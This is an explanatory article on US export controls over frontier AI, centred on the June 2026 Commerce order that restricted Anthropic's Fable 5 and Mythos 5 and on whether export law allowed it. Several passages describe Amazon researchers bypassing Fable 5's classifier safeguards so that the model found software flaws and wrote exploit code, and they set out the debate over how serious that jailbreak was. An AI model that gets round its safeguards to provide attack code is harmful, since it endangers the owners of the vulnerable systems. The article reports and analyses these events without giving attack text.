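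These complaints apply much more to the chip controls than to the control on weights. Most countries outside the exempt list faced a cap on their chip imports, which mattered to any government hoping to build data centres and to any American company hoping to supply them. The weights entry would have affected American developers less, because BIS had found that they already kept their best weights private, and they could still place copies in their own data centres in most countries. It would have hurt some foreign customers, such as an Indian bank that wanted to run a frontier model on its own servers. But BIS's stated reasons do not make a case against controlling weights. BIS seems to have withdrawn the entry because it was part of an unpopular chip rule.

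### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

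A press release does not remove an entry from the control list, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, even though many law firms reported a rescission. As the law firm Pillsbury points out, that left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The entry was still there in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

BIS made one attempt at a formal change in early 2026, sending a rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrawing it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as rescinding parts of the 2025 framework and introducing a simpler one. The delay also caused confusion about older chip controls. On 31 May, BIS had to confirm that its 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries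 of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 by publishing an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS acknowledges in the new rule that the 2025 regulations had never been enforced.

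### Controlling rented computers instead

The new rule deals with a gap that grew while BIS was not enforcing the old one. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and how data centres there supplied computing power to China.

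BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the centre will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million units is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. A 2025 White House figure gives nearly the same ratio, equating 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

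The new threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 12 million units would perform 1.5×10^18 operations a second. Running nonstop at full speed, the chips would take more than two years to reach the 10^26 operations that triggered ECCN 4E091. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run, and BIS adds together the computing power of digitally linked data centres.

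The control also covers chips that are already installed. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, a change from a permitted customer to a prohibited one counts as an in-country transfer. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its operator needs a US licence. Operators who already had such customers had 90 days to obtain one. BIS reviews applications case by case and made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

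BIS's authority to do this is contested. It had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that its 2023 chip rule already covered such rentals of computing power. National Law Review mocks the idea that BIS had this authority all along and only now discovered it.

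The new rule affects models only indirectly. If a data centre rents computing power to a company that then provides AI models to Chinese customers, that power can count towards the 12 million units, according to Legal 500. But the licence requirement still applies to the chips, and model weights no longer have their own entry. They presumably fall under EAR99, the category for unlisted items. An American developer sending a copy of its best model to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai would then need a licence only if an end-user or end-use control applied, or if BIS had sent it a letter requiring one.

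## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The department relaxed the restriction on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic and the administration gave conflicting accounts of how dangerous the original problem was and whether the company had refused to fix it.

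### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, relied partly on filters called classifiers. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answered it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their software.

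Glasswing had begun in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and a few dozen organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. This growth had already caused trouble with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency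 was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

People close to Anthropic say the government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one who said the company had told officials the release date several times and that they did not object. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that another told Reuters the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

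### Amazon's report and the first letter

After the release on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. Then, on 11 June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other developers. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

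An administration official said the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

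Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any foreign country, or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered, for example, a bank in Lyon, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. It applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

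His stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of ECRA that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the EAR's end-use control on military intelligence. Lawyers dispute whether either provision supports a worldwide restriction on access.

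Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to infer from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the problem. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

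A jailbreak also doesn't fully explain the concern about foreign military intelligence, since an American criminal could use it just as easily. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

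Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the letter, and said the rules did not require them to. Jassy called Bessent only about a day before the letter, so any evaluation of Amazon's findings in between must have been quick.

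### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the requirement in Lutnick's letter took effect immediately and the company said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but they too had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made American customers feel the order's effects. However, Anthropic faced criminal penalties for any mistake and described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so it's hard to see how it could have verified their citizenship in an evening.

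The order also affected American allies. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks gave the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June, saying that the jailbreak defeated the safeguards separating a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Administration officials made a similar claim to Fox Business. Its article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The administration did not publish evidence for this.

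Anthropic claimed that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its 30 June post, it said that three less capable models had found the same flaws as Fable 5: Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also asked eight models to reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. All eight succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

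Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier can't perfectly separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If someone gets one of these requests past the classifier, the safeguard has failed, but the answer is unlikely to help an attacker. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had unlocked only routine defensive work of this kind. A "universal" jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and the company said nobody had found one for Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the US government, the UK's AISI and others.

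If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, Amazon's results are not evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But the technique might have unlocked abilities that those results didn't show. Weaker models can find easy flaws, and the administration feared that Fable 5 could be made to find hard ones. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, a minor weakness in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than a major one in a weaker model's. Anthropic replied that the technique was too narrow to reach the dangerous abilities, but it based that claim on its own testing.

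Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the findings should never have led to an export control. Her opinion carries weight because she has long experience in this field and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but she was judging the report and does not describe repeating the experiments or testing how far the technique could go.

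More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter to Lutnick supporting Anthropic. Moussouris, one of the signatories, said the others had not read Amazon's report. The letter shows that many defenders thought the restriction would do more harm than good, but it isn't independent evidence about the bypass.

CAISI was in the best position to settle the question. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because the government's own testers were impressed even by the original safeguards, which had supposedly created the emergency.

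### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the control "reluctantly" after he refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there had been a retreat or that the company had ever refused to fix anything, and said that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

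These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and argued to them that the bypass was minor, but the evidence that it refused to repair the safeguards is much weaker. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details of the threat, and it later trained a new classifier to block the technique. A source familiar with the government's thinking criticized the company's attitude as much as any refusal, telling Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

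### Suspicions of retaliation

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. The Pentagon had wanted permission to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, which barred military contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan report that no American business had received this designation before. Months earlier, Sacks had also accused the company of scaring people about AI to obtain regulations that would suit it.

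This history led people to suspect that the June order was further punishment. Sacks denied that it was linked to the earlier disputes. There are some reasons to believe him. The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and later that month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The quarrel over Glasswing's membership gave officials a separate reason to worry about who was using Mythos. The Pentagon dispute may still have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, but no public evidence shows that they issued the order in retaliation.

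### The second letter brings back Mythos 5

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, took part in the talks with Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz. By 16 June the two sides had reached an impasse, but they resumed talks and Lutnick sent Brown a second letter on 26 June.

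Lutnick removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention any change for Fable 5, and he reserved the right to revise the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

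He explained the change by citing "significant progress" in the talks, his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for future releases. He said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the listed organisations but did not describe the safeguards or say how the government had chosen the organisations.

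The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model, since it knew every organisation on the list, whereas anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. Oddly, though, Anthropic's foreign engineers could now work on Mythos 5 without a licence, while the letter left the restriction in force on Fable 5, the better-protected version of the same model.

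### The controls end on 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a third letter, 18 days after the first. The table shows who needed a licence after each letter. Some people who did not need one still had no access, because Anthropic had suspended the models for everyone.

| Who wants to use the models | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Ohio | No licence | No licence | No licence |
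| An Indian engineer at Anthropic on a work visa | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| A French engineer at a US company on Annex A | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| A French student in Boston | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence |
| A bank in Lyon | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence |

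Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

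Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say publicly which changes had reduced those risks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* points out that it was particularly unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreigners, the concern in the original letter. The third letter allowed every foreigner to use both models again, so the government had decided either that the new safeguards were enough or that restricting access by nationality was not the best way to control the risk.

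### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. Anthropic had said from the beginning that it did not think any developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks.

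The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, so programmers asking for ordinary coding and debugging help would more often get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to suppress the reported behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. The additional false alarms partly match her prediction, although Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce them.

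Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government. It would give designated agencies early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it built in response. It would dedicate teams and a "significant" amount of computing power to joint research. Finally, it would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. Separately, Anthropic had begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

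Some of these voluntary commitments continued existing work, as Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. The commitments are also quite vague. Anthropic did not say how early agencies would get access, how much computing power it would provide or who would decide whether a jailbreak was significant. This matters because Lutnick could restore the controls if he thought Anthropic had not kept its word, and the company could then lose its foreign customers overnight.

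### Who could use Mythos 5 after 1 July?

Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, but reports conflict about Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that day that both models were available again to "their respective users", and that this restored the situation from before the order. Anthropic may have added to the confusion by noting on its announcement that access to both models "is now restored", without saying for whom.

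In the announcement, Anthropic said that it had restored Mythos 5 only for the US organisations that the government approved on 26 June, and that it was still coordinating with officials to expand access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Chatham House described the same arrangement on 2 July. Bove was right about Fable 5 but overstated the return of Mythos 5. The organisations still waiting probably included many of the roughly 150 that Anthropic had invited in early June. 9to5Mac's *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases* reported at the time that the programme had partners in more than 15 countries.

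Export law no longer required those partners to wait. Anthropic could have given Mythos 5 to a foreign hospital on 1 July without a licence if no other export restriction applied, but it chose to keep consulting the government about who should have it.

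## Did export law permit the June 2026 order?

Export law probably permitted only part of the June 2026 order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a plausible legal basis for controlling who received the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for trying to keep both models away from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. He had a much weaker basis for requiring a licence whenever a foreigner anywhere used either model over the internet. No court has ruled on the question.

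Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the general case for the government: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist to govern. But a resemblance to other controlled products isn't enough, and Lutnick needed a specific power. The case for the order rests on four premises:

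1. ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and these models qualified.
2. The EAR let BIS require a licence by letter when foreign military intelligence might obtain an item, and this risk justified a worldwide requirement.
3. An AI model is "technology".
4. Giving someone remote access to a model "releases" it.

Lutnick cited both ECRA and the EAR, and either might have been enough on its own to authorize the order. But neither could apply to ordinary subscribers unless remote use counts as some kind of export.

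### Were the models "emerging technologies"?

Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA's provision on emerging technologies. It clearly allows the kind of letter he sent, since it lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. However, it covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection requires a slow procedure.

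Under that procedure, several departments jointly identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would stop the technology from spreading. They must also let the public comment. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, described ECRA as effectively requiring an "interagency, regular order process".

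There is no public sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through this process. Anthropic had released them only three days before the letter, which left no time for public comment. The government could reply that it doesn't have to identify products one at a time, and that it had already identified a broader category. BIS asked for comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but that request covered the entire field and did not decide which parts of it are essential to national security.

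ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, was still in the regulations in June 2026, though it was not enforced. It also gives the order little legal support, because it did not cover remote access.

This premise is therefore weak. Lutnick might have avoided the problem by citing another part of ECRA, section 4813(a)(15) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021). It provides for letters telling individual companies that they need a licence, and it isn't limited to emerging technologies. But courts usually judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and published accounts of the letter mention only the emerging-technology provision and the military-intelligence rule.

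### Can a risk from a few countries justify a worldwide requirement?

The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, gave Lutnick a better starting point. BIS can use it to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the control list, so it didn't matter that neither model had an enforceable classification.

The rule also covers the military-intelligence services of the countries it names "wherever located", so it includes a Russian military spy in Paris. Spies can also use front companies in friendly countries, so a letter limited to customers in China and Russia would be easy to evade. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in a Mondaq article (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

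But the rule gives little support for requiring a licence for every foreigner. BIS may require licences under it for "specific exports" that present an unacceptable risk. All use by every foreign person is hardly a specific export, and Lutnick gave no reason to think that foreign students, banks and hospitals in general were likely to pass the models to spies. Outside the listed countries, the rule covers only military-intelligence services that BIS has named, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

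BIS has often sent is-informed letters about chips, but Just Security points out that those letters dealt with particular customers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. When the Commerce Secretary chooses a level of control under the emerging-technology provision, he must consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A requirement that treats Canada like Russia is hard to reconcile with that duty.

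The rest of the military-intelligence rule also fits the order badly. A company applying for a licence must tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence user or use, and BIS presumes that it should refuse. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a bank in Lyon, it would have had no military-intelligence user or use to describe, but BIS would still have started from a presumption of denial. That presumption made the order closer to a ban than the phrase "licence requirement" suggests.

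"Military-intelligence end use" covers only developing, making, operating or maintaining weapons and other listed military items to support a military-intelligence service. Breaking into a hospital's computers would not normally qualify. BIS can still restrict exports intended for the service, whatever it plans to do with them. But the rule depends on who might get the item, and the jailbreak that officials discussed with Anthropic concerned what any user could make Fable 5 do.

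This premise is reasonably strong for a letter covering the named countries and customers with suspicious links to them, but weak for one covering everyone else.

### Is a model "technology"?

Model weights fit ECRA's definition of technology fairly well, since it covers information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. But in his second letter, as quoted by Axios, Lutnick restricted "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" without saying whether he meant the weights, the source code or the whole service.

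Mayer Brown says the June 2026 order was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word had nothing to do with AI. Lutnick didn't say which item the information in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was necessary for.

Mayer Brown says the EAR use "required" where ECRA uses "necessary", which could make the EAR's definition narrower. But Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review quote the EAR as using "necessary". The disagreement matters less because Lutnick had not identified an item under either test.

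The government could instead classify a model as software. Software is also an item under ECRA, so BIS could still use the military-intelligence rule to stop Anthropic from sending a copy abroad. But the government would lose much of its control over access by foreigners inside the United States, since the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. Anthropic could let a French student in Boston use the model without giving her any technology or source code.

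A court would probably accept that BIS can control a model's weights, however they are labelled. That wouldn't settle whether customers who never receive the weights need a licence.

### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Nearly everyone who lost access in June was a user of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

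BIS had taken the opposite view for years. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt with rented computing power, foreign administrators at a cloud provider, and software that customers use online without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied heavily on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website after sending the letter. An agency can change its position, but Lutnick did not explain why BIS had done so.

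BIS's 2016 rule on export definitions also weakens the government's case. Under that rule, a foreigner's inspection of an item releases technology only if the inspection reveals the technology. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said a brief look at an item might reveal nothing, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A customer who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet sees the corrected spreadsheet but learns almost nothing about the billions of numbers that produced it.

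ECRA's own definition of "export" gives the government somewhat more latitude. It "includes" transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner" and the "release or transfer" of technology to a foreigner inside the country. The word "includes" suggests that other acts might count too. Perhaps BIS could have written a rule covering remote access to models, but it had none in June 2026.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to give BIS this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein thinks the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. Mayer Brown also takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power.

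That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law. Even if the bill had given him clear authority over remote access, Lutnick would still have needed a reason to require a licence for a bank in Lyon.

A more general objection is that such a large power should not be found in old definitions. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic or political significance. Nine months before the order, Mark and Scher (2025) argued in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency would need new legislation to license the release of AI models. Courts might apply the doctrine less strictly to national security, so this objection is less certain than the one based on BIS's own rules.

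If remote use isn't an export, Anthropic may not have needed to shut anything off. Lutnick required a licence before "export, re-export, or transfer", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot or API access, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. On his reading, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers as long as it didn't give them the weights. Relying on that reading would have been risky, because a wilful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

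### Does distillation turn use into a release?

The government would most likely reply that users can copy a model by distillation without receiving its weights. On this argument, access amounts to a release if someone can reproduce the technology from enough of the model's answers.

The Harvard Law Review anticipated this argument and answered it with a comparison to object code. BIS excludes object code from the deemed export rule, even though it knows that engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing access to a chatbot one.

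Distillation is not a perfect parallel to reverse engineering a large program, because it is much more common and could be easier. But it also requires an enormous number of answers, as the campaigns against Claude showed. At most, the argument supports treating that sort of mass extraction as a release, not one student's conversation.

### Could the answers themselves be exports?

On Rozenshtein's theory, Fable 5's answers could themselves be controlled technology, even if using the model released nothing about it. He suggests that the controlled items these answers help someone make or use could be equipment and software for cyberattacks.

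The Commerce Control List has entries related to "intrusion software", which roughly means software designed to evade or defeat a computer's protections and then take data or run an attacker's instructions. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software.

Fable 5 is hard to place under 4D004, even though it can write attack code, because of the entry's "specially designed" requirement. Anthropic built a general-purpose model that also writes emails and business software, and being good at hacking doesn't make a product a specialised hacking tool.

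The technology entry is more promising for the government, but it has exceptions for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for the software so that they can fix it, and for information exchanged to respond to a cyberattack. If a German engineer uses Fable 5 to find a flaw and explain it to the software's maker, the explanation should fall outside the entry. If a ransomware gang asks Fable 5 for help turning the same flaw into an attack, the exceptions don't apply, and the answer might be a controlled export under Rozenshtein's theory.

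BIS also has a licence exception for these cybersecurity items that covers most customers in friendly countries. Lutnick could override it with a valid letter, but the exception suggests that BIS didn't write these controls to keep the items from French banks.

Amazon's findings don't fully fit the theory, because its researchers were testing the model rather than attacking anyone. Some of the flaws involved in their tests were reportedly already public, and the EAR doesn't cover published information.

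A simpler objection, raised in Harvard Law Review, is that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The answers he might have worried about did not yet exist when he sent the letter. Rozenshtein's theory could support a requirement to block certain answers, but it is a poor defence of an order that also covered ordinary requests, such as those for recipes.

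The table applies the arguments above to several foreigners whom the order might have affected. Its conclusions are assessments, since no court has decided any of these cases.

| Situation | Is it an export? | Does the military-intelligence rule support a licence requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Lyon receives a copy of the weights | Yes | Possibly, if spies might obtain the copy |
| An Indian engineer at Anthropic handles the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export | Only with some reason to suspect diversion |
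| A French student in Boston asks Fable 5 questions | Probably not | No |
| A bank in Lyon uses Mythos 5 online | Probably not | Doubtful |
| A Russian military spy in Paris uses Fable 5 under a false name | Probably not | Yes, if remote use were an export |

### A better rule for keeping models from spies

An export rule might not reach the Russian spy, even though he is exactly the person Lutnick wanted to stop. Another BIS rule, Section 744.6, could reach him. According to BIS's overview of these controls, it restricts what Americans may do to support certain foreign military-intelligence services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, the 2021 rule that introduced these restrictions, clarified that they apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR.

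ECRA expressly allows controls on Americans' activities relating to foreign military-intelligence services. Relying on this power avoids the argument about whether remote access is an export. If Anthropic knowingly ran Mythos 5 for the GRU, it would be providing a service that supports Russian military intelligence, even though the weights stayed in the United States.

The government could presumably have used this rule to demand better checks on suspicious customers, but it could not have used the rule to exclude French students or Anthropic's engineers from India. The rule works best when a company knows whom it is serving, and a careful spy would try to hide their identity. Still, the rule fits the reason given in Lutnick's letter much better than a worldwide requirement does.

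### Did other departments have to approve?

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that the letter needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is probably correct under the military-intelligence rule, which provides only that BIS may inform a company of a new requirement. Under ECRA, the Commerce Secretary must consult other departments when he sets up the process for sending such letters, but that does not necessarily mean he must consult them about every letter.

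His answer works less well for the emerging-technology provision. Under that provision, several departments take part in identifying a technology, and the Secretary may set the level of control in coordination with them. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the comment period that ordinary rulemaking requires, but it separately requires public comment for identifying emerging technologies. If Lutnick wanted to use this provision, he should have followed its procedure.

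Kessler also hinted at a broader use for these letters. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer take part in its voluntary review of frontier models. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

This may work very well as a warning, but it is doubtful as a statement of law. BIS can send a letter under section 744.22(b) because of a risk involving military intelligence, but not because a company declined to join a voluntary programme. Officials might have more reason to worry about a model if its developer refuses testing, but they would still need some evidence linking the model to one of the risks in the regulations.

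### Free speech and encryption

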